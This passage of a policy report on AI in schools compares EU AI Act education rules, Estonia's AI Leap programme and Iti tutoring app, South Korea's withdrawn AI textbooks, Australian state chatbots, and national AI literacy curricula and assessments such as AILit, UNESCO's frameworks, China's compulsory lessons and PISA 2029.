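Falcon is an Emirati language model. None of the 12 tools is mainly a teaching product, and nearly all are the kind of public application that the guide warns about. The guide's suggested uses include generating ten grade 8 mathematics questions with answers, checking a geography essay for language errors, writing a story about recycling for grade 3, and explaining Arabic grammar for grade 6. Pupils in grades 3 and 6 are under 13, so the last two examples fit the age rule only if an adult operates the tool.

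The list has a clear advantage over England's standards because a parent can check its 12 names in a minute. But a parent cannot tell from a name whether the tool will write a whole essay, and the ministry relies on pupils not to ask for one.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates products by the decisions that people use them to make. Chumachenko and colleagues list the uses in education that count as high-risk:

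- deciding admissions or assigning pupils to schools
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including automated grading and using the results to steer their learning
- determining which level of education suits a pupil
- monitoring pupils during tests to detect cheating

A high-risk system needs risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation, activity logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Public bodies must also make sure it is registered before they deploy it. These duties exist because a faulty system could keep a pupil out of a school or flag an honest pupil for cheating.

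The Act also forbids systems that infer pupils' emotions in educational institutions, such as a camera that scores how attentive a class looks. Chumachenko and colleagues cite research showing that facial movements are poor evidence of feelings, because expressions vary with context, culture and the individual. England, by contrast, demands that products detect distress. Software that does this from a pupil's typed words is probably outside the Act's ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or voice.

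Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. The main dates for schools and their suppliers are now:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as publishing summaries of their training data |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those in education (originally 2 August 2026) |
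| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Act's rules on prohibited practices already apply despite the delay. But a school that buys an automated essay marker in 2026 will do so more than a year before the high-risk duties begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market will have a grace period.

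Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system used in education is high-risk. An ordinary chatbot that a pupil uses for homework may never be. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, or even to write the whole assignment, the chatbot does not admit, grade or place the pupil, or watch for cheating. The maker of the underlying model has duties, but they do not include protecting the pupil's learning. If the teacher then uses the same chatbot to grade the assignment, the Act treats that use as high-risk, and the school may take on duties that normally belong to the developer.

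Under the Act, a tutoring program that tests pupils and uses the results to choose their next exercises could be high-risk, while a chatbot that does their homework is not. This distinction makes sense for a law meant to prevent unfair decisions about people, but a ministry worried about basic skills needs its own rules.

### When an approved product gains an AI feature

All of these instruments rely on a product staying roughly the same after someone approves it. Suppose a primary school has used a word processor for years, and an update adds a button that drafts paragraphs. The school's ten-year-olds can now use generative AI, although the school never decided to allow it.

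In April 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the Department for Education was ensuring that suppliers disclosed AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education, and that schools and parents consented before primary pupils could use them. The minister's reply, *Primary Education* (Bailey, 2026), referred to the standards and said that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply. Schools that rely on consent to process data must obtain it properly, including from parents when required. Bailey did not promise to make suppliers get consent before giving pupils access to AI features.

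A rule about conduct still applies after the update, but pupils may break it without realising. A ten-year-old told not to use AI could easily accept a suggested sentence in a familiar program.

Approved lists are the least suited to products that change, because an updated product usually keeps its name. The Emirati ministry approved Canva without specifying a version, so the approval seems to cover any features Canva adds later. It listed ChatGPT as version 5, which avoids that problem, but the entry will be out of date as soon as OpenAI replaces that version.

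Under England's standards, a developer that adds a feature should review the product's stated purpose, announce any new uses and test the new version for safety before release. A word processor that gains a drafting button should then offer a draft only after the pupil has tried to write something. However, a company that sells office software to everyone may not consider the button an educational product, and at present nobody would correct that mistake. Certification would help only if the Department for Education retested products after major updates.

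Under the AI Act, the drafting button would probably not count as high-risk, but an automatic marking feature could. In the version of the Act first adopted, an older system could also lose its grace period if its design changed significantly.

The most practical safeguard is a contract condition requiring the supplier to give notice of new AI features and leave them off until the school turns them on. A single primary school has little chance of negotiating this with Google, which is one reason for governments to bargain on behalf of many schools. Google's planned "on/off" switch would give schools part of this protection if it covers every AI feature and stays off after updates.

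The English standards are even harder to apply to search engines. Under them, an AI summary above the search results should offer a hint before it answers a homework question, but it may give the full answer straight away. The first web page listed may contain the same answer, and nobody expects a search engine to hide that page. There is some reason to treat the two differently, because the summary saves the pupil from choosing, reading and comparing pages. A school can reasonably turn off summaries for younger pupils on its own accounts.

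### Does any standard require evidence of learning?

None of the instruments described here requires a supplier to show that pupils learn more with its product than without it. England comes closest. Suppliers there must not exaggerate what their tools achieve and must support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence", though those that make no claims about learning need no evidence of it. Developers of products for pupils should also publish a child-development impact plan that sets out which outcomes they will measure and when they will review them. The plan does not show whether the product improves learning.

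The certificate proposed for England will focus on safety, and the government has dealt with effectiveness separately. It funded a pilot of an "edtech evidence board", which found that schools had a "persistent challenge" in understanding which products would meet their needs (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). Ministers also planned to appoint evidence checkers as part of a training package worth up to £5 million (Cumiskey, *Ministers plan to appoint edtech evidence checkers*). The department's testbed study considered randomised trials as one way to measure products' effects.

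Testing a tool's safety separately from its effect on learning makes sense. A tester can find out in days whether a chatbot gives a 12-year-old dangerous advice, but a good trial of learning takes at least a term, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Trials are also expensive, so requiring one before approval would favour the largest companies.

Schools may mistake a safety certificate for a recommendation. A product could block all harmful content, protect every record and still leave pupils worse at algebra. To reduce this risk, the department could ask suppliers that market a product as a tutor to publish test results within a year of certification. Pupils would take the test without the AI, and the results would appear alongside those of a comparison group. This would cost much less than a large national trial, and would also help the department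 learn whether its rule about withholding answers works.

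## When governments supply the AI themselves

A government that sets a product standard still leaves schools to find, pay for and manage the product. Under state supply, the government takes on that work by buying, building or licensing AI tools for its schools. It can do so in three ways:

- It can license a commercial chatbot by paying for accounts in an existing product. Estonia has done this for teachers with ChatGPT and Gemini.
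- It can commission an educational tool that companies build or adapt to its requirements. Estonia's app for pupils and South Korea's AI textbooks are examples.
- It can build a public tool, as New South Wales did with NSWEduChat.

Some tools fall between these forms. South Australia's EdChat is a government chatbot, but the state developed it with Microsoft. Even a department that writes its own application will usually rent the underlying language model, because training one costs far more than a school system can spend.

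### Why supply it, and why not

The simplest argument for state supply is equal access. Companies charge for their best models, so some families can buy a better chatbot than others. AI Leap, the foundation that runs Estonia's programme, argues that free tools let all students benefit "regardless of economic background". Free access removes the cost to families, but pupils may still benefit unequally, as they did in the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

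A government can also negotiate terms that a single school could not. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonia's agreement bars the technology companies from training their models on student data and requires them to store the programme's data in agreed data centres. A pupil who opens a free account at home accepts the supplier's terms.

Estonia has only 1.36 million people, so it lacks the bargaining power that usually comes with size, but it could offer OpenAI publicity. The deal was OpenAI's first with a government for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions, and OpenAI announced that Estonia was "setting an example for the world". Countries that sign much later will have less publicity to offer.

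Critics object that a state may come to depend on one supplier, that costs may rise, and that governments are adopting the tools before anyone knows whether they work. Estonia and South Korea plainly did begin before anyone knew. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the March edition of the Stanford review, found no high-quality causal study of American school pupils among papers collected up to October 2025.

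### How Estonia set up AI Leap

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) takes its name from Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s. According to Eurydice, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research started AI Leap with technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, and with support from the president's digital advisory board. The original plan, described in the ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, covered 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers from September 2025.

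The pilot year eventually included all 154 upper secondary schools and about 4,900 teachers, according to a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with help from AI. The year's budget was €4 million, or about €160 for each pupil and teacher. The ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia split it equally.

Teachers got access first, with free premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts and training from August 2025. Schools also set up learning communities where teachers compare what has worked in their lessons. By mid-2026, 67% of schools had an active one, according to slides by AI Leap's director, Visak (2026).

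Pupils had to wait for the app, partly for legal reasons. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that pupils did not want it and that the law did not allow it. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, and the rules protecting children's data were a further barrier. Parliament amended the law in December 2025, and pupils got the app in late January 2026, halfway through the pilot year.

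### An app that asks questions first

The pupils' app, called Iti, runs on ChatGPT, but OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu changed how it responds. If a pupil asks ordinary ChatGPT for an essay about Greek gods, it writes one. Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Apolitical describes several other design choices:

- Developers test the app continuously against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps pupils plan, notice their own mistakes and explain their reasoning.
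- It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short.
- If a conversation contains warning signs, it directs the pupil to Estonian support services.

The Estonian requirement reflects a problem with buying from abroad. Only about a million people speak Estonian, so a foreign company has little commercial reason to perfect its models' Estonian. AI Leap works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' language and cultural accuracy, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The institute has also started to benchmark models on Estonian language, culture and safety, and those tests will still be useful if Estonia changes supplier.

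### What the first year showed about teachers

By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts, up from 59% in December. Weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523 over the same period. The March figure is close to the number of teachers with activated accounts, so it may count some people twice, once for each product.

The best-known Estonian figures in OpenAI's *Responsible AI in Education* (November 2026) come from AI Leap's own teacher survey. Of the 828 teachers who responded, 794 used AI at work. The 723 who estimated the time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary that checks OpenAI's report against its sources, points out that OpenAI sells the product and that most of the figures on teachers are self-reported.

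There are two more reasons to treat the 1.8 hours as an upper estimate. About 96% of the respondents used AI, while only 71% of all teachers had activated an account. Some respondents may have used other accounts, but keen users were probably more willing to answer. The English trial also found a saving of only 25 minutes a week, but it covered just lesson preparation in science, so Estonian teachers could have saved more by using AI for other work.

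In *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article for the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, AI Leap's programme manager, Piret Oppi, cautions that frequent use of AI does not by itself make teachers ready to teach with it. Teachers also need to understand what a chatbot can and cannot do, and to redesign tasks so that they can see how a pupil reached an answer.

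### Why few pupils used the app

About 7,700 pupils had activated the app by March 2026. Just under half of them used it each week, or fewer than one in five of the pupils in the programme. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students, close to the number entitled to it in the pilot year. Some pupils may have had no chance to use it at first. Even in May, only 130 schools had signed the contract for the app.

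The people who tried it were not enthusiastic. Across 182 responses, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and had a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning that the share of people who would not recommend it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would eagerly recommend it. This group is small and may not represent all users. Around 900 pupils who tested the app in late 2025 had reacted better, and liked being asked questions rather than given answers.

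Kivi's (2026) master's thesis at Tartu, *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, reports what seven mathematics teachers said about their pupils' use of AI. The teachers said pupils used AI widely, mostly to get solutions quickly. Pupils had not taken to the state's app, they said, because its step-by-step approach did not always suit what pupils wanted or were used to.

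Seven interviews are too few to establish this for the whole country, but the explanation suggests a limit to what governments can achieve by supplying AI. Pupils given the tutoring version in the Turkish trial had no plain chatbot available during the sessions, whereas an Estonian pupil who finds Iti slow can open free ChatGPT in another tab. So a government can supply a tool that makes pupils think and still have little effect on homework, because the pupils most inclined to copy are the least likely to choose it. The app is more likely to have an effect in lessons, where a teacher can ask the class to use it.

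Handing out accounts was also not enough to ensure equal access. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), and was most surprised by the gap between schools. In some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. AI Leap and two youth organisations also held discussions with 950 pupils in 18 schools. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026), pupils wanted clear agreements on using AI, and they said most often that AI could not replace teachers and classmates.

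### Expansion before the results

The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out whether the app helps pupils learn. The research includes more than 9,000 pupils, according to Visak's slides. The researchers will combine standardised tests with chat logs and also track motivation, persistence and study habits.

Giving the whole country the app at once was fair to pupils but made the app harder to study, because researchers cannot easily compare pupils who have access with similar pupils who don't. They can still compare versions of the app or encourage a randomly chosen group to use it, but with so few regular users, any effect of encouragement would be hard to detect.

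Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but OpenAI's November report contained no measured learning results. In the report, OpenAI rightly wrote that activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and that governments should insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. By that standard, OpenAI would ideally do no more than provide data for the Estonian trial, although the involvement of two universities is some protection.

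Estonia expanded the programme anyway, extending it in September 2026 to vocational schools and basic schools, which cover grades 1 to 9. Euronews (2026) gives the two-year target as 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers. An Irish parliamentary committee has also heard about the app, which is part of a three-year pilot, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

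The expansion does not yet give basic-school pupils access to Iti, and the money and effort go into training their teachers, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Some people in schools consider this too passive. Visak told the newspaper that "we are not blind" to younger pupils' heavy use of AI. The Estonian state supplies no chatbot to pupils below grade 10, although Estonia is often cited as a country that embraced AI while Norway restricted it. Norway advises that pupils can begin using AI cautiously in grade 8.

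### Can Estonia leave?

AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. The work ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026, so pupils were already using the app while the assessors studied it, and Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reported the findings in September. The experts described 12 things that could go wrong without estimating that they would. AI Leap's summary includes several that concern dependence:

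- A supplier could raise its prices and make the app a burden on the state budget.
- A service that the app relies on could fail and disrupt teaching.
- An outside company controls the app, so it could convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state.
- Schools could lack the means to meet their legal duties, although they are responsible for pupils' rights.

The experts also listed a risk in reducing this dependence, because an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure could be worse and less secure than one that uses a foreign cloud service. This makes dependence harder to avoid than critics sometimes suggest. If OpenAI doubled its price, Estonia could pay, switch to Google or use a weaker model of its own, but the weaker model might hurt pupils more than the higher price would hurt the state.

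Estonia's best protection so far is having two suppliers. Teachers have both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Visak's slides mention learning apps based on each. The 19 criteria also help because they describe how a tutor should behave whatever model it runs on. Changing supplier would still take work, since teachers have built lessons and habits around particular products.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

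South Korea's programme was much larger and lost its legal standing within a semester. In June 2023 the education ministry announced that it would introduce AI digital textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in 2025 and extend them to other subjects by 2028. Private publishers developed the textbooks for the ministry's approval. The software used each pupil's answers to estimate what they had mastered, chose exercises to match, and showed the teacher how the class was doing.

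Many parents and teachers objected before pupils had used the textbooks. In 2024 more than 50,000 people signed a petition asking parliament for a delay, largely because of concern about screen time. The ministry approved 76 titles at the end of November 2024, only about three months before the school year began. In December the National Assembly voted to remove their status as official textbooks, but the acting president vetoed the bill in January. The ministry kept the launch date but let schools decide whether to take part in the first year.

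The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025, in grades 3 and 4 and the first years of middle and high school. About a third of schools signed up. The share was close to 100% in the city of Daegu and under 10% in Sejong, which suggests that the regional education office's attitude mattered a lot.

A new government took office in June, and on 4 August 2025 the Assembly reclassified the textbooks as supplementary material. Korean schools have to use approved textbooks, which the state pays for in compulsory education, but supplementary material is optional and has to be funded from a school's own budget. According to press reports, the number of schools using the AI textbooks fell from about 4,100 in the first semester to 2,100 in the second.

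The press estimated that the government spent about 1.2 trillion won (roughly $850 million) and the publishers another 800 billion won. The publishers had built the products because the ministry promised a national market, which then disappeared. Several went to court. Companies may now want a guaranteed payment before they develop an educational tool for a government.

The episode is evidence that the policy failed, but it is weak evidence about whether adaptive exercises work. The low take-up may not reflect what teachers thought of the textbooks. Schools knew in March that parliament had already tried to downgrade them, so even a teacher who liked them had reason to wait. One semester also did not show whether pupils learned more or less.

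Its lessons for generative AI are mostly about procurement. These textbooks adapted exercises within a fixed curriculum, whereas an open chatbot can respond on any subject, make things up and write a pupil's homework, so it needs more checking before launch. But a chatbot has a political advantage because it does not have to replace anything. Teachers who distrust it can continue the lesson without it, which is harder to do with an official textbook. Making the new textbooks part of the compulsory curriculum before teachers had any experience of them made any problems more serious.

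### Public chatbots in Australia

New South Wales and South Australia both tried their chatbots in a small number of schools first, so a serious fault would not have affected the whole state.

These states own more of the product than a government that licenses ChatGPT. They can decide what the chatbot refuses to do, which year groups can use it and how long to keep conversations. The department can in principle switch to a better model without teachers having to learn a new program. The World Bank recommends separating the model from the application in this way. But the department has to employ people who can maintain the software and respond when it goes wrong, which a small country might struggle to do.

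Evidence that state chatbots improve learning is weak. EdChat was popular in its pilot, but the pilot had no comparison group. The contrast with Estonia suggests only that pupils will use a state chatbot if they find it helpful. The staged introductions would have been a good opportunity to measure learning gains, because for a time some schools had the chatbot and similar schools did not.

### National agreements with OpenAI

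Estonia's agreement has become a model for others. OpenAI now runs a programme called Education for Countries and lists Estonia, Greece and the Italian conference of university rectors in its first group. The company offers ChatGPT accounts along with teacher training, certificates and joint research on learning. A ministry with few experts may welcome such a package. But one company could then supply the tool, train the people who use it and help measure the results, which makes an independent assessment harder to find.

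The Greek government supplies AI to schools with conditions attached. Two ministries issued a joint decision on AI in secondary schools in May 2026, which 박 describes based on OpenAI's account. Schools take part voluntarily, and trained teachers supervise. Each participating school appoints an AI coordinator, and a privacy assessment is required before use begins. The decision forbids fully automated grading and the profiling of pupils or teachers.

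Most early results from other countries come from the supplier. More than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan have completed training, and 90% say ChatGPT Edu is useful for their work, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *900 Million Weekly Users Drive OpenAI’s Education Expansion*. In Slovakia, preliminary surveys found a saving of about five hours a week, but the respondents were university staff. That is 12 times the saving in the English trial and nearly three times the Estonian estimate. These estimates vary too widely for a ministry to base a staffing plan on any of them. OpenAI's own *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* argues that more capable AI makes teachers more important.

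### Consent, pace, evidence and exit

Governments can judge these arrangements against the 2026 Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms, which sets out principles of teacher-led learning, open standards and public control of data. An open standard is a published technical format that any company can use, so schools can move lessons or records from one system to another.

The Charter covers platforms that ministries run themselves, but its principles also suit licensed chatbots. Estonia does well on teacher-led learning and has contractual control over data. It is weaker on open standards, because a conversation or custom assistant made in ChatGPT may not work in Gemini. A government-run chatbot makes all three principles easier to follow, though a state could still build one that stores everything in a format other systems cannot read.

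| | Teacher consent | Pace | Evidence | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | Teachers got tools and training first and decide how much to use the app | All upper secondary schools in one year | Usage data and surveys; trial results still to come | Two suppliers, but a domestic replacement might be worse |
| South Korea | Many teachers objected; schools could choose in the first year | National launch about three months after approval | One semester of use, with no clear result on learning | Parliament withdrew official status, at great cost |
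| New South Wales | Trial schools used it before others | Two rounds of trials, then all public schools from Year 5 | School trials | The state owns the application and could change the model |
| South Australia | Trial schools used it before others | Eight schools, then all public high schools | Usage and satisfaction, without a comparison group | The state controls the tool but relies on Microsoft's technology |

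Teacher consent seems to explain more of the difference between Estonia and South Korea than speed does. Both countries launched nationally, and Estonia did it in a single year. But Estonian teachers had the tools for several months before pupils did, and they kept their textbooks. The countries also differ in many other ways, including size and politics, so two cases are not enough to be sure.

A government can drop a tool most easily before schools depend on it, but that is also when it has the least evidence for doing so. A contract could reduce this problem by setting a date for the decision and naming the result that would justify renewal, such as a minimum gain on a test taken without AI. Estonia is well placed to try this because, if the Tartu trial finds no benefit from the pupils' app, the state could stop paying for it and keep the teachers' accounts and learning communities, which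 do not depend on the app.

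## Teaching pupils about AI

Learning about AI means studying the technology itself, including how it works, where it goes wrong and when not to use it. This differs from learning with AI, which means using it to study something else, such as algebra. An Estonian pupil could use the state's app every day for a year without finding out why chatbots make things up.

A government can require lessons about AI and still restrict its use, because a curriculum order neither permits nor forbids any tool. The United Arab Emirates requires AI lessons from kindergarten but recommends generative AI tools only from age 13. Denmark likewise advises schools to start lessons about AI before pupils use it.

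Such lessons need very little equipment, and some can be taught without a chatbot. In one example from the AILit Framework, a set of learning goals from the European Commission and the OECD, one pupil plays a robot and classmates give it rules for sorting pictures of rubbish. They watch what the "robot" does with a picture that doesn't fit the rules, then discuss how a system could use patterns in data instead. This teaches the class the difference between following rules and learning from examples.

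### What the Commission and the OECD mean by AI literacy

AI literacy combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, it lets pupils "engage, create with, manage, and shape AI" and judge its benefits and dangers. Those four verbs are the framework's four domains, which contain 19 competences:

| Domain | Competences | What pupils learn |
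| --- | --- | --- |
| Engage with AI | 7 | To recognise AI, judge its output and consider its effects on people and the environment |
| Create with AI | 4 | To develop their own ideas with AI and respect other people's work |
| Manage AI | 4 | To decide which parts of a task to give to AI |
| Shape AI | 4 | To investigate, test and improve AI systems |

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. One competence in the first domain is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. At the basic level, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they check AI recommendations for restaurants in their home town. At the advanced level, they compare conflicting AI accounts of a historical event with trusted sources.

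One competence in the third domain is deciding whether to use AI at all. Beginners match tools to school tasks with their teacher's guidance. Later, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and defend their choice. Advanced pupils break an essay into steps, from choosing a topic to proofreading, and work out which steps need their own reasoning.

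Only one of the 19 basic-level classroom examples, making an image on a theme such as "winter", clearly requires pupils to use generative AI themselves. A primary school that bars pupils from using AI could therefore teach nearly all of the basic level. The advanced level would be harder to teach under such a ban, since one project combines a text generator, an image generator and a coding assistant.

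The Commission and the OECD published a draft of the AILit Framework in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. The draft had 22 competences, and its fourth domain was "designing AI", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The main changes, according to Rowe (2026) in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, are that the final version adds the three levels, puts more weight on reflection and self-regulation, and treats refusing to use AI as a choice that can be responsible and informed. Teachers and others had asked for something they could use in existing subjects, rather than a new subject.

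The nonprofit CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work. CodeAI receives funding from technology companies, so the work could be biased towards using AI. But it includes a competence on whether to use AI at all, and many of its lessons need no AI tool, which suggests that any such bias had little effect.

### UNESCO's frameworks for students and teachers

UNESCO published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. *AI Competency Framework for Students*, by Miao and Shiohira, has four dimensions: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Students progress through three levels, called Understand, Apply and Create. Each dimension has one competency at each level, for a total of 12.

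UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* has five dimensions: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and AI for professional learning. Each dimension has one competency at each of three levels (Acquire, Deepen and Create), making 15 in total. AI pedagogy means knowing how to teach with AI, so the framework covers learning with AI as well as learning about it.

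UNESCO expects more technical work from students than the Commission and the OECD do. It wants students to become "co-creators" of AI and makes system design a quarter of its framework, whereas the Commission and the OECD replaced "designing" with the looser "shape". A specialist computing teacher could use UNESCO's framework fairly directly, but a history teacher would probably get more from the Commission and OECD examples.

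### Compulsory lessons in China

Neither framework requires schools to teach anything. China has gone furthest towards making AI lessons compulsory, although its best-known requirements come from cities. The national education ministry issued guidance on AI education in November 2024, according to the Australian Government Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025). Beijing's city authorities followed in July 2025 with a plan that requires at least eight class hours a year from that September. This is easily mistaken for a national rule because journalists also use "Beijing" to mean the national government.

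Zou (2025) reported in *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* that Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make AI education compulsory. The lessons reached more than 1,400 schools. Hangzhou, a technology centre in eastern China, started in the same month with at least ten hours a year in every grade, according to Gong (2025) in *From robots to reality*. Guangzhou and Chengdu also have teaching plans.

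Eight class hours a year is about one lesson every five weeks. Over 12 grades, that adds up to 96 lessons, or roughly three weeks of full-time schooling. This is enough time to explain how a model learns from data and why it makes mistakes, but too little to train engineers.

Lessons become more technical as pupils get older. Primary pupils learn how a smart speaker recognises a voice, and lower secondary pupils study machine learning and misinformation. High school pupils in Hangzhou design AI systems and build agents, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to roll out AI general education* (2025). Some schools start this work earlier. China Daily's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* describes sixth-graders who, with their teacher's help, built an agent that converses as Qian Xuesen, the pioneer of China's space programme. The teacher's guidance matters because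 China's national guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI generation on their own.

SenseTime and Baidu, which both sell AI, help write standardised textbooks for these lessons, according to Getting Smart's *From Compliance to Coherence*. The companies know the technology well, but textbooks they help write are unlikely to argue strongly against using their products.

In 2026 China announced a national action plan for AI literacy at every stage of education. The plan promotes teaching AI across subjects rather than as a specialist elective for a few pupils, according to the Macao Government Information Bureau.

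### The Emirates, India and the United States

The United Arab Emirates made AI lessons compulsory from kindergarten to grade 12 in the 2025–26 school year. The lessons are part of a broader computing and innovation course, so its teachers can teach them without a separate timetable slot.

India has offered AI as a secondary school elective since 2020. In October 2025 its education ministry announced that pupils would learn AI and computational thinking from grade 3, at about age eight, starting in the 2026–27 school year. Because India is so large, training the teachers will be much harder than writing the curriculum.

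The American executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, created a White House task force, called for a national student competition, and told the education secretary to prioritize AI in grants for teacher training. It also asked agencies to seek partnerships with companies and nonprofits that could supply teaching materials. In July 2025 the education department told states and districts that they could spend existing federal grants on AI. The student competition opened in August.

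The order does not require schools to teach about AI. Federal law bars the department from controlling the curriculum, so states and districts decide whether to teach the subject, to whom and for how long.

| | Status | Hours a year | Grades | Who teaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | Compulsory from September 2025 | At least 8 | Primary and secondary | Schools can use a separate course or existing subjects |
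| Hangzhou | Compulsory from September 2025 | At least 10 | All | Schools choose how to deliver it; the city's plan includes teacher training |
| United Arab Emirates | Compulsory from 2025–26 | Part of a computing course | Kindergarten to 12 | Teachers of that course |
| India | Secondary elective since 2020; wider teaching planned for 2026–27 | – | From 3, under the plan | Existing teachers, after training |
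| United States | Federal encouragement only | Local decision | Local decision | Local decision |

### How PISA 2029 will test it

PISA adds an "innovative domain" to its core subjects in each round, and in 2029 this will be media and AI literacy. The OECD released a first draft of the assessment framework in early 2026. In it, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, define the subject as the ability to engage effectively, ethically and responsibly with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. They divide it into five competences:

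- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly
- accessing and using digital content and tools
- analysing and evaluating
- participating and collaborating
- creating

The expert group recommends giving a quarter of the test time to analysing and evaluating, another quarter to creating, and the rest to the other three. Some tasks will be short. In "To Use AI or Not?", for instance, students consider several situations and say in which ones they would use a chatbot.

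Longer tasks will take place on a simulated computer. In the sample task, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending news story through a chat program and asks whether it is true. The student opens the story, searches a simulated web and compares sources, a method called lateral reading. The student then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links and evidence. A follow-up could ask the student to make a social media post with a simulated AI system.

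The main part of this task would have made sense in 2015. A student could do it perfectly without knowing anything about AI, and a weak reader would struggle however much they knew about it. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues rightly note that AI now produces and selects so much media, and they argue that the two literacies therefore belong together. But if many of the final tasks are like this one, countries with strong readers will tend to do well, and a ministry could wrongly credit its AI lessons for the result.

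An earlier test, ICILS, may be more useful for that purpose. The education research association IEA runs this international study of pupils aged 13 and 14. According to IEA (2025), the 2028 round will include AI tasks in the computational thinking section, which was optional in 2023 but will now cover all participating countries.

PISA will also ask students about their opportunities to learn about AI at school. Their answers will show whether students who had lessons score higher, but not whether the lessons caused the difference. Because the results are published in a ranking, the test also gives ministries an incentive to teach the subject. AI literacy could therefore become a standard part of the curriculum before anyone has shown that the lessons work.

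### Will pupils need these skills at work?

Governments mostly justify compulsory lessons on economic grounds. China's ministry linked its guidance to developing innovative talent, and Getting Smart describes the Gulf states' plans as part of an effort to diversify away from oil. An OECD briefing paper (2026) gives some support to this argument, finding that a lack of skills is holding back the adoption of AI and that AI is raising the skill level that jobs require.

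However, the briefing is about people who already have jobs, and it recommends training workers throughout their lives. An eight-year-old in 2026 will start work in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Higher skill requirements could also mean that employers want better writing, mathematics and judgement, which schools were already expected to teach.

The case for teaching pupils about AI is stronger when it does not rest on future jobs. The Commission reports that 68% of teenagers already use AI. Many more see videos and posts chosen for them by AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites a 2024 report by TeachAI and the consultancy EY in which almost half of Generation Z scored poorly at identifying AI's shortcomings, such as whether it can make up facts. TeachAI promotes AI education, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Still, the result suggests that young people do not learn AI's limits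 just by using it, and they need to know those limits now, whatever their future job.

### Can schools teach them?

There is little evidence that teaching pupils about AI works, partly because researchers have few good ways to measure AI literacy. According to Alioto and Lazzari, in *Towards an Integrated Pedagogical Framework of Assessment*, existing assessments are fragmented and mostly test technical understanding. A pupil might correctly explain a neural network in such a test and still believe a quotation that an AI tool made up.

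The PISA 2025 results on lessons in judging AI output were mixed, but research on misinformation is a bit more encouraging. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people resist manipulation better if they have already seen its common tactics, such as emotional language and missing facts. Pupils who have seen a chatbot invent a source may therefore be more careful with the next one, though the effect may not last for years.

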